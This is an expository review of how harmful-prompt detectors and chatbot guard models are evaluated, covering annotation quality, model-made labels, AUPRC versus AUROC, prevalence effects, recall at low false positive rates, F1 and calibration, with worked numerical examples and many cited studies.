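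Twenty texts give only a rough estimate, and it does not measure annotators' F1 on ordinary traffic, where harmful texts are much rarer. The audit also checks for missed cases only among texts with high detector scores, so it will miss any kind of message that both the annotators and the detector miss.

Besides the audits, the team held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and rewrote the instructions when auditors and annotators disagreed. They also periodically split the labelled data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged any text whose score conflicted with its label. Auditors then checked a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, people relabelled all the flagged texts.

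### Labels made by language models

The cheapest option is to let a model label everything. Pinterest reports that labelling with language models costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times as fast. Chatbot researchers have used automatic labels for years. For example, OpenAI's moderation service labelled every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* points out that using one classifier throughout makes comparisons between chatbots fairer. But the LMSYS-Chat-1M labels could not fairly test OpenAI's service, because the version that produced them would get a perfect score.

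Makers of guard models now use several models at once to label data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba built a training set of 1.19 million prompts and replies. Several versions of Qwen voted on whether each unlabelled item was safe, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The resulting labels had an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled validation data.

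The team then split the data in two, much as OpenAI had, and trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half. They labelled an item in the other half "controversial" if the two models disagreed about it. Afterwards, another Qwen model helped correct the labels. OpenAI sent doubtful labels to people, but in this procedure models mostly correct one another. Voting reduces random mistakes, but models from one family probably share many of their errors.

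Model labels with an F1 of 0.9 against human labels may be good enough for training, but they would seriously limit a test set. F1 is the same whichever set of labels counts as correct, so a detector that matched the human labels perfectly would score only 0.9 against the model labels. A detector that copied the models' mistakes could score higher.

Human checks of existing labels give very different results depending on the items checked. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that two computer science students reviewed 128 items from a guard model's training data. One agreed with all the labels and the other with all but one. Even with no errors in 128 items, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends up to about 3%. The students were also checking existing labels and explanations, which probably makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch.

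Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, instead looked for hard cases in WildGuardMix, the data behind the guard model WildGuard. They trained classifiers on part of the data, then selected prompts from the rest that the classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Human annotators labelled 1,275 of these prompts, and their labels matched the originals on only 72%. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the prompts were selected for difficulty, the 72% is not an estimate of accuracy for the whole dataset, and the disagreement between annotators means it is not a clear measure of error on the hard prompts either. Still, a check on 128 mostly easy items would be a poor test of label quality on prompts like these.

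When people disagree about which prompts are harmful, a model's measured agreement with them depends on whose labels are used. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the labels of two people and a language model on 1,050 pairs of prompts and replies. All three gave the same label to 90.29% of the pairs. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other marked 103, and the model marked 163. The model's labels matched the first person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. The model would therefore easily pass a check against the first person's labels, but it would mark far too many pairs as harmful by the second person's standard.

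*IndicSafe* (2026) used more annotators, 18 people who speak English and at least one South Asian language. GPT-4o's labels for chatbot replies agreed with theirs at an average kappa of 0.64. Both studies measured agreement on replies or whole exchanges, so agreement on prompts alone could be higher or lower.

Dobi and colleagues compared labels from models and people against labels settled by experts. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, recall was 8 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for a single trained reviewer, and 14 points lower for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than the reviewer's, but its precision was 4.3 points lower. Compared with the single reviewer's F1, a majority vote of three model labels scored 1.8 points lower and a majority vote of three people scored 3.4 points higher. A panel of people was clearly the best option in this test, though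 newer models may do better.

For rare harms, a model's false alarms matter more than its misses. If θ is the true prevalence, r the model's recall and f its false positive rate, the share of items that it labels harmful is:

rθ + f(1 − θ)

If self-harm makes up 0.04% of prompts, even a very good model, with a recall (r) of 90% and a false positive rate (f) of 0.1%, would correctly label 0.036% of all prompts as self-harm and wrongly label about 0.1%. Nearly three quarters of the "self-harm" prompts in the resulting test set would be about something else. A researcher who knows r and f can recover the true prevalence by subtracting f from the measured share and dividing by r − f, but this does not show which labels are wrong.

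The correction also assumes that errors are equally likely on all kinds of text, which may be false. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label news comments and compared the results with majority votes by crowd workers. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% of 1.25 million comments toxic, while the crowd called 7.6% toxic, so at most about a third of Haiku's toxic labels could match the crowd's. Haiku made mistakes much more often on comments that used "you" or similar forms repeatedly. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without such a word and 51% of those with four or more. One friendly comment recommended reading an article, and Haiku labelled it toxic when it said "you" but not when it said "they".

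Haiku did not show this bias in chatbot dialogues, so the bias may not affect prompt benchmarks. But an overall agreement score would not have revealed it, and labels for prompts could have similar biases that nobody has looked for. Yue and Vance propose using model labels only as a first guess. In their method, the model's scores help choose which comments people label and help predict the labels of the rest. The human labels are then used to correct the predictions. With Haiku's labels, toxicity had appeared to rise as reply threads got deeper, but with the crowd's labels it fell slightly. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false rise.

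## How the precision-recall curve and AUPRC work

Precision, recall and F1 describe a detector at a single threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can make a useful detector look useless. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends only on the order in which a detector's scores rank the prompts. At its recommended threshold, Perspective API had an F1 of only 5.3% on ToxicChat, but Inan and colleagues found that its AUPRC on ToxicChat's prompts was 0.532, not far behind the 0.588 of OpenAI's moderation service. Testers rarely know which threshold an operator will eventually choose, and AUPRC lets them compare detectors without choosing one.

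### Lowering the threshold one prompt at a time

Suppose a detector scores 20 prompts, three of them toxic, and a tester sorts them from highest score to lowest. The toxic prompts are at ranks 1, 3 and 8. The tester starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then lowers it to flag one more prompt at a time.

| Prompts flagged | Newest flag | Toxic prompts caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
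|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | 1 | 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 2 | benign | 1 | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | toxic | 2 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | benign | 2 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | benign | 2 | 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 6 | benign | 2 | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 7 | benign | 2 | 5 | 67% | 29% |
| 8 | toxic | 3 | 5 | 100% | 37.5% |
| 20 | benign | 3 | 17 | 100% | 15% |

The precision-recall curve plots these pairs, with recall on the horizontal and precision on the vertical axis. Each new false alarm moves the curve straight down. Each newly caught toxic prompt moves it to the right, and also up unless precision is already 100%. This gives the curve a sawtooth shape. A perfect detector would rank the three toxic prompts first, so its curve would stay at 100% precision until recall reached 100%.

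### Average precision

A common way to measure the area under this curve is average precision (AP):

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold, and R₀ is zero. Each term is the area of a rectangle. Its width is the recall gained at that step, and its height is the precision after the step. A step that adds only a benign prompt gains no recall, so its rectangle has no width. That leaves three terms in the example, each with a width of one third:

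AP = (1 + 2/3 + 3/8) / 3 = 0.681

When no two prompts share a score, AP is the average of the precision values at the ranks of the toxic prompts. A benign prompt lowers AP only if a toxic prompt ranks below it, so the 12 benign prompts at ranks 9 to 20 have no effect.

### Why straight lines can overstate the area

Some software instead joins the points with straight lines and adds up the areas below them. This causes little error when every prompt has its own score. In the example, it gives 0.638, slightly less than AP. The method is less accurate when many prompts share a score, because the points on the curve are then far apart.

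Suppose the same detector reports only three levels: "high" for the prompt at rank 1, "medium" for ranks 2 to 8 and "low" for the rest. The operator can flag one prompt, with 33% recall and 100% precision, or eight prompts, with 100% recall and 37.5% precision. No threshold catches exactly two of the three toxic prompts, but the operator could catch two on average by flagging the "high" prompt and a random half of the seven "medium" ones. This would also cause an average of 2.5 false alarms, for a precision of about 44%. A straight line between the two points on the precision-recall curve would overstate this precision as 69%.

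Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain why joining points on the precision-recall curve with a straight line is wrong. Between two thresholds, the number of false alarms rises in proportion to the number of extra toxic prompts caught, but precision is a ratio and does not change linearly. They recommend calculating the intermediate points from the counts of toxic prompts caught and false alarms. For the three-level detector, a smooth curve through such points has an area of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for the straight line. AP is lower still, at 0.583, because it applies the lower precision to the whole step between thresholds.

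The error can be much larger when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich describe a dataset with 433 positive and 56,164 negative examples, and a classifier with only one known point on its curve, at 2% recall and 100% precision. Connecting points with straight lines gave an area of 0.50, while the correct method gave 0.031.

Drawing a straight line between points can inflate the area under the curve even for a detector that gives every prompt the same score. On the 20 prompts, this detector's AP is 0.15, the precision it gets by flagging everything. But some software always starts the curve at zero recall and 100% precision, and the area under a straight line from there to 100% recall and 15% precision is 0.575.

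*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten popular programs on a classifier that gave only a yes or no for each blood cell. The programs produced six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. AP generally gave the lowest values, and joining the curve's points with straight lines gave the highest. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first or last depending on the software. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to state which program, version and method they used.

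This advice is relevant to moderation services that return only coarse ratings. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, converts ratings such as low, medium and high into numbers and computes AUPRC from them. For Microsoft's Azure service, which rates each category from 0 to 6, Inan and colleagues reported precision, recall and F1 instead of AUPRC.

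*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which introduces a guard model for Taiwan, does state its method. It uses straight lines between points on the curve, with scores based on the probability of the model's first word. These probabilities should rarely be exactly equal, so the method probably made little difference to the results.

### What a random ranking scores

If a detector's scores are unrelated to toxicity, the prompts it flags at any threshold contain about the same share of toxic prompts as the whole dataset. The curve is then roughly a flat line at that share, called the prevalence, so the AUPRC is about equal to the prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, put this baseline at 0.5 for equal numbers of positive and negative examples and 0.09 for one positive example per ten negative ones.

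The rule is less accurate for small datasets, where a random order sometimes puts a toxic prompt at the top. For 20 prompts, three of them toxic, the average AP over all possible orders is 0.27, well above the prevalence of 0.15. For the test half of ToxicChat, with 362 toxic prompts out of 5,083, the average AP is 0.073 and the prevalence is 0.071.

An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on its makers' test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat. About 48% of the prompts that Inan and colleagues collected were unsafe, compared with 7% of those in ToxicChat, so random rankings would have scored about 0.48 and 0.07. Precision falls as prevalence falls, so Llama Guard would have scored lower on ToxicChat even if the prompts there were no harder to judge.

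Conversely, a very low AUPRC can still be much better than chance. An early model that Markov and colleagues trained on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. If self-harm was as rare there as in their random sample (0.09% of texts), a random ranking would have scored well under 0.01.

### Ten times as many benign prompts

The main alternative to AUPRC is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) traces the method to tests of radar and other sensors during the Second World War. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence.

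The 20 prompts contain 3 × 17 = 51 pairs of a toxic and a benign prompt. The toxic prompt at rank 1 outscores all 17 benign prompts, the one at rank 3 outscores 16, and the one at rank 8 outscores 12. The toxic prompt scores higher in 45 of the 51 pairs, so AUROC is 45/51 = 0.882.

Replacing every benign prompt with ten copies that have the same score makes toxic prompts much rarer without changing the detector or making any prompt harder to judge.

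| | 17 benign prompts | 170 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15% | 1.7% |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| AP | 0.681 | 0.408 |
| False alarms when the detector catches two toxic prompts | 1 | 10 |
| Precision at that threshold | 67% | 17% |
| False alarms when it catches all three | 5 | 50 |
| Precision at that threshold | 37.5% | 5.7% |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 29% | 29% |

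AP is now (1 + 2/12 + 3/53) / 3 = 0.408. AUROC stays the same because the number of wrongly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs both grow tenfold.

A person who sends a benign prompt is no more likely to trigger a false alarm than before. But at the threshold that catches every toxic prompt, a moderator who reviews the flags now has to read 53 prompts to find 3 toxic ones, up from 8. If the operator blocks flagged prompts automatically, 50 of the 53 blocked prompts are harmless.

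The same relationship holds for any detector. If θ is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, precision is:

rθ / (rθ + f(1 − θ))

When toxic prompts are already rare, halving θ roughly doubles the number of false alarms for each toxic prompt caught. To keep the same precision and recall, the detector would need about half the false positive rate.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same effect in a larger simulation. They combined 1,000 positive examples with 1,000 negative ones, and then with 10,000. At 50% recall, one of their simulated classifiers produced 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but its ROC curve did not change.

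### The case for AUPRC over AUROC

The standard argument for AUPRC is that AUROC can hide a large number of false alarms. Davis and Goadrich point out that the false positive rate compares false alarms with all negative examples, so when there are very many negatives, even a large increase in false alarms barely changes the rate. Precision instead compares false alarms with the positive examples that the classifier catches.

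To see the difference, suppose we add 1,000 obviously harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, to the original 20, and the detector scores them all below the original 20. At the threshold that catches all three toxic prompts, the false positive rate falls from 29% to 0.5%. AUROC rises from 0.882 to 0.998. But the detector still flags the same eight prompts at that threshold, five of them wrongly, and AP is still 0.681.

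ToxicChat probably has many such easy prompts, since 45% of its prompts scored so low on Perspective that nobody read them. If another detector also ranks these below every toxic prompt, removing them from the test lowers its AUROC but does not change its AP.

Two detectors can also have the same AUROC but differ at the top of the ranking. A second detector that put the three toxic prompts at ranks 3, 4 and 5 would also have an AUROC of 45/51, or 0.882, but its AP would be only 0.478 because its two highest-scoring prompts are benign. With ten copies of each benign prompt, its first 20 flags would all be wrong, and its AP would be 0.090, compared with 0.408 for the original detector. The original is the better choice for an operator who can accept only a few false alarms.

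Davis and Goadrich prove that if one classifier's precision is at least as high as another's at every level of recall, its ROC curve is also at least as high everywhere. AUPRC and AUROC can therefore rank two classifiers in opposite orders only if the classifiers' curves cross.

A ranking with a higher AUROC can have a much lower AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich compare two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. One puts over half of the positives near the top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other has an AUROC of 0.875 but an AUPRC of 0.038.

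Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar conflict in real data when they tested five programs for finding genes in a worm's genome. The data contained 111 known genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054, and most of its flags would be wrong at almost any useful threshold. Another program had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, but an AUROC of only 0.772. Saito and Rehmsmeier also argue that precision is easier to interpret, because it is the share of flags that are correct.

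*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this case with a theorem about which ranking mistakes each measure penalises most.

AUPRC can also be less stable than AUROC when there are few toxic prompts. If the top toxic prompt in the example swapped places with the benign prompt at rank 2, AP would fall from 0.681 to 0.514, but AUROC only from 0.882 to 0.863. Beam used simulations to compare how well the two measures distinguish classifiers of similar quality, given the random variation between samples. AUROC was generally better, but AUPRC was better for comparing strong classifiers of rare outcomes, which may well include the best detectors of toxic prompts.

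### How AUPRC became customary for chatbot moderation

Precision-recall curves were already common in information retrieval, the study of search systems, when Davis and Goadrich wrote about them. They spread more slowly in other fields. Saito and Rehmsmeier looked at 33 biology papers that tested classifiers on imbalanced data and found that 22 used ROC analysis and only four used precision-recall curves.

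The use of AUPRC in chatbot moderation goes back at least to OpenAI's 2022 paper, in which Markov and colleagues used it to compare their detector with Perspective API, track the detector's progress during active learning, and compare training methods. They don't explain the choice, but their objection to using plain agreement to check annotators would also be a good reason to prefer AUPRC to accuracy.

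Inan and colleagues adopted AUPRC for Llama Guard in 2023, stating that they were following Markov and colleagues. They add that it focuses on the trade-off between precision and recall, highlights performance on unsafe content and helps with choosing a threshold. The last reason applies to the curve but not to the area under it, since an operator cannot choose a threshold from a single number such as 0.681. Neither paper cites Davis and Goadrich or Saito and Rehmsmeier, so researchers in this field may have adopted the measure more because earlier papers used it than because of the arguments for it.

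Later papers on guard models also used AUPRC. Tasawong and colleagues chose it to be "in line with previous studies", including the Llama Guard paper, and because it covers the full range of thresholds. They report F1 and false positive rates in an appendix. Chu and colleagues chose AUPRC because it does not depend on a threshold. They used it to compare their guard model with the version of Llama Guard they built it from. They also report the false positive rate, because they found in practice that false alarms annoy users and increase maintenance costs.

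AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold, which is a good reason to prefer it to F1, but AUROC has the same advantage. The argument for AUPRC over AUROC applies when toxic prompts are rare, and benchmarks often make them much more common than they are in real traffic. For example, two of the three parts of SEA-SafeguardBench contain roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, so ranking their prompts at random would give an AUPRC of about 0.5.

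Chu and colleagues assembled a dataset in which 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, close to the rate in ToxicChat, but raised the share to 20% in their test set. The original Llama Guard model had a precision of 84% there. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 63% if only 7.18% of the test prompts were unsafe.

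## What AUPRC hides and which measures fill the gap

The usual argument for AUPRC is that toxic prompts are rare. McDermott and colleagues reject it. They argue that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which errors cost the most, and that rarity does not settle this. They begin by writing both measures in terms of the false positive rate:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR]

AUPRC = 1 − P(benign) × E[FPR / share of prompts flagged]

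P(benign) is the share of prompts that are benign. E averages the quantity in brackets over the toxic prompts, with the threshold set at each toxic prompt's score in turn.

The earlier example had 20 prompts, with toxic ones at ranks 1, 3 and 8. Setting the threshold at each of those ranks produces 0, 1 and 5 false alarms among the 17 benign prompts. The average FPR is 0.118, and subtracting it from 1 gives an AUROC of 0.882. For AUPRC, the tester divides each FPR by the share of prompts flagged at that threshold, which is 1/20, 3/20 or 8/20. The average of the results is 0.376. Multiplying it by 17/20 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.681, the same as average precision (AP).

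P(benign) is the same for every detector tested on the same data, so the important difference is the division by the share of prompts flagged. That share is small near the top of the ranking, where the detector has flagged few prompts, so each false alarm there counts for more.

### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a benign prompt ranked directly above a toxic one. The example contains two mistakes, one at ranks 2 and 3 and the other at ranks 7 and 8. Correcting either one raises AUROC from 0.882 to 0.902. Correcting the higher one raises AP from 0.681 to 0.792, but correcting the lower one raises it only to 0.698.

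They state as a theorem that correcting the higher-ranked of two mistakes always raises AUPRC more, which is slightly too strong. Moving the jth toxic prompt up from rank k + 1 to rank k adds j / (k(k + 1)) to the sum of precisions that AP averages. Because j grows further down the list, a lower correction can add more. Suppose a ranking starts with ten benign prompts, followed by ten toxic ones, one benign and one toxic. Swapping the prompts at ranks 10 and 11 adds 0.009 to the sum, while swapping those at ranks 21 and 22 adds 0.024. The rule holds whenever precision falls as the threshold drops, which is normal for a useful detector.

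### Groups with different prevalence

AUPRC's extra weight on high-scoring prompts can also favour some users over others. Suppose a benchmark pools prompts from two groups of users, one of which sends toxic prompts much less often. A detector that gives accurate probabilities will rarely give that group's prompts high scores, so most mistakes among high-scoring prompts will involve the other group. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the share of toxic prompts in one group approaches zero, the correction that would raise AUPRC most is almost certainly in the other group. A developer who chooses between versions by AUPRC may therefore improve the detector mainly for the group whose prompts are more often toxic.

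They tested this first on simulated data, with 5% positive cases in one group and 1% in the other. In one experiment, they repeatedly corrected the single mistake that most improved the chosen measure. In another, they shuffled the scores by up to three places, kept the best of 15 shuffles by that measure, and repeated this 25 times. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC mostly improved the 5% group, and in the shuffling experiment the AUROC of the 1% group fell. However, each group had only 200 cases in the first experiment and 100 in the second, so the 1% group had about two positive cases in the first and about one in the second.

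The results on real data were mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four datasets common in fairness research and compared groups by sex and race. Where the groups had similar prevalence, AUPRC showed no consistent bias. Where prevalence differed more, a high AUPRC was more strongly associated than a high AUROC with an advantage for the high-prevalence group. The correlation between the prevalence gap and the size of this effect was 0.905. The datasets contain tabular data, not chatbot prompts, and their prevalence gaps were much smaller than the fivefold gap in the simulation. The effect could matter for a benchmark that pools languages or products, but its likely size there is unclear.

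### Which errors cost the most

McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The papers most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve but not the area under it.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, for uses where misses are especially harmful, and for sharing scarce resources fairly among groups. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

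Chatbot operators differ in which errors matter most to them. One that fears a catastrophic miss, as Anthropic did over biology queries, should care about toxic prompts far down the ranking. But one that refuses every flagged prompt on a general-purpose chatbot needs to avoid false alarms at high scores, because those stop innocent users. The second operator's needs are a good reply to the case against AUPRC, and McDermott and colleagues allow for them in their own advice.

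*Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of predicting missing links in networks, reports that AUROC agreed less with performance at the top of the ranking as the data became more imbalanced. Imbalance may not determine how serious each error is, but it makes AUROC a worse guide for people who act only on the highest scores.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, agree with McDermott and colleagues. They object that AUPRC mixes the quality of a ranking with an unstated judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and they would measure the two separately. In Beam's simulations, AUROC was usually about 10% better at telling similar classifiers apart, so even someone who wants the highest AUPRC may sometimes do better to search by AUROC.

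AUPRC averages over many thresholds that an operator would never use, so it is an imprecise guide even for an operator who cares mostly about false alarms. Hu and colleagues compared two simple detectors on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts. One counted how often a language model refused each prompt in 100 tries, and the other was the crude detector based on the word "Cannot". Both had an AUPRC of 0.793, but when limited to flagging at most 1% of benign prompts, the refusal counter caught no toxic prompts and the crude detector caught 13%. The model apparently refused some benign prompts all 100 times, so no threshold could separate them from the most clearly toxic ones.

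### One detector at two prevalences

Because AUPRC rises with prevalence, the same detector can look very different on two benchmarks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.701 on ToxicChat, where 7% of prompts are toxic, and 0.927 on a hand-labelled subset of LMSYS-Chat-1M, where 26% are. (Inan and colleagues, who derived the scores differently, reported 0.626 on ToxicChat.)

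Recall at a fixed false positive rate does not depend on prevalence, so it can show whether one dataset's prompts were easier. At a 1% false positive rate, Llama Guard's recall was 49.7% on ToxicChat and 67.5% on the LMSYS-Chat-1M subset, so prevalence does not explain the whole gap. Hu and colleagues attribute a similar gap for OpenAI's moderation service to the subset having fewer ambiguous prompts. The service scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts in the subset above 0.5, compared with 14.9% of those in ToxicChat.

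Prevalence accounts for much of the rest. At the 1% threshold on ToxicChat, Llama Guard made about 180 correct flags and 47 false alarms, a precision of 79%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 94% at the other dataset's prevalence. Its higher recall on that dataset brings precision to 96%, so most of the gain at this threshold came from the larger share of toxic prompts.

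### Recall at a low false positive rate

Hu and colleagues suspect that recall at a very low false positive rate is the most relevant measure in practice, because providers tolerate so few false alarms. Their detector, MULI, uses the scores that a chatbot already computes for every word or word fragment that could begin its reply. Toxic prompts tend to raise the scores of openings such as "Sorry", even when the model goes on to comply. MULI combines the scores using logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns a weight for each opening. This adds almost no computation, but an operator needs access to the chatbot's internal scores.

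The table gives results on the test half of ToxicChat. The last four columns show recall at each false positive rate.

| Detector | AUPRC | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 0.913 | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| Llama Guard | 0.701 | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's service | 0.631 | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| "Cannot" detector | 0.540 | 70.7% | 34.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% |

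At a false positive rate of 0.1%, MULI caught 154 of the 362 toxic prompts (43%) and Llama Guard caught 19 (5%). MULI had an advantage because it was trained on the other half of ToxicChat, but it still caught 33% when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts instead.

The crude "Cannot" detector has the lowest AUPRC in the table, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught more toxic prompts than Llama Guard or OpenAI's service. On the LMSYS-Chat-1M subset, OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.976, not far above Llama Guard's 0.927. At a 0.1% false positive rate, however, the service caught 63.7% of toxic prompts and Llama Guard caught 7.3%.

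### How many benign prompts a test needs

The test half of ToxicChat has 4,721 benign prompts. A false positive rate of 0.1% allows about five false alarms, and a rate of 0.01% allows none. So the last column of the table is the share of toxic prompts that score higher than every benign prompt, and each detector's result depends on its highest-scoring benign prompt. For MULI, that prompt is a request for "naughty lines" to say to a partner. If ToxicChat's annotators had labeled it toxic, MULI's strictest threshold would have been lower.

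The actual false positive rates are also uncertain. If a threshold flags four of the 4,721 benign prompts, its actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.2%. If it flags none, the actual rate could still be almost 0.08%, about eight times the nominal 0.01%. A tester would need 100,000 benign prompts to expect even ten false alarms at a rate of 0.01%.

This problem is worse in smaller tests. Chu and colleagues report that their guard model's false positive rate was 3.7 percentage points, or 94.9%, lower than its strongest rival's, which implies rates of about 0.2% for their model and 3.9% for the rival. They had at most 1,867 prompts left for testing, so a rate of 0.2% would be no more than about four false alarms. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference between the models is still convincing.

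Large chat logs can supply more benign prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses WildChat to set thresholds at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Over that range, one guard model's recall on 105 requests that a chatbot had answered rose from zero to 68%.

The kind of benign prompt matters as much as the number. A threshold that rarely flags ordinary questions may flag many harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Latent Guard, a detector that reads a language model's internal state, on disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts. At its published threshold, Latent Guard flagged harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, so its flags carried almost no information about harm. For every language model tested, the share of harmful prompts it missed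 and the share of harmless prompts it flagged added up to about 100%.

### From rates to daily false alarms

Most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. In 2024, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge ToxicChat's prompts. It caught 71.8% of the toxic ones with a false positive rate of 1.4%. MULI caught 86.7% at the same false positive rate. The table applies GPT-4o's rates to 100,000 prompts.

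| | 7.1% toxic | 0.1% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 7,100 | 100 |
| Toxic prompts caught | 5,098 | 72 |
| False alarms | 1,301 | 1,399 |
| Precision | 80% | 5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all prompts are benign in both cases. But when toxic prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, 19 of every 20 flags are wrong. To reach 50% precision on that traffic with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%.

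Van Calster and colleagues object to setting any fixed minimum for recall or maximum for the false positive rate, because what is tolerable depends on prevalence and on the other rate. They recommend measures such as net benefit, which require an explicit statement of costs. In their medical example, a doctor who operates whenever the probability of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Net benefit therefore counts each false alarm as one ninth of a correct detection:

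net benefit = (toxic prompts caught − false alarms / 9) / all prompts

An operator with the same tolerance would gain from using GPT-4o's verdicts when 7.1% of prompts are toxic, since 5,098 − 145 is well above zero. At 0.1%, 72 − 155 is negative, so the operator would do better to flag nothing. An operator who would accept 100 false alarms to catch one toxic prompt would still gain at this lower rate, because 72 − 14 is positive. The hard part is choosing how many false alarms to accept for each toxic prompt caught, which most benchmark papers don't do.

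### F1 and the threshold behind it

Many operators never adjust a detector's default threshold. F1 at that threshold reflects their use better than AUPRC does, but two detectors with the same F1 can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their guard model with seven others on their company's benchmark. Their model's F1 for user requests was 88.8%, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, was 88.5%. When thresholds were set so that each model flagged at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues explain that reasoning models, which write out reasoning before giving a verdict, tend to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to remove wrong flags also removes many correct ones.

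Iris Content Guard must also flag more than 5% of safe requests at its default threshold. When it flags 5% of them, its recall is 78.6%, and at that recall F1 could not exceed 88.0% even if every flag were correct. The reported F1 is 88.8%, so the default threshold must be lower and the recall higher. The default may therefore suit reviewers of old conversations better than an operator who blocks prompts. Ovalle and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds on a labelled sample of one's own conversations.

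F1 and AUPRC can also rank models differently. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the higher AUPRC (0.905 against 0.845), but LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (77.6% against 69.0%). Qwen3Guard ranked the prompts better, but its default threshold was less suited to ToxicChat. An operator with labelled data could set a new threshold and would probably prefer Qwen3Guard. Without such data, LLaDA-Guard would be the safer choice on these results.

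When harmful items are rare, a few errors can also change precision, and therefore F1, by a large amount. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a test on 945 chatbot replies, of which 6.5% were harmful. Fifteen more false alarms and one more miss reduced precision from 68.9% to 56.8%. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures on whether correct probabilities give the best expected score, and on whether the measure either ignores the consequences of errors or accounts for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

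### Whether the scores are honest probabilities

AUPRC, AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave all three metrics unchanged, even though a near-certain case of abuse would have a stated probability of about 1%. Accurate probabilities matter to an operator who sets a threshold based on how harmful each type of error is, or who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers.

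Calibration is the agreement between a detector's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Testers usually measure it by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

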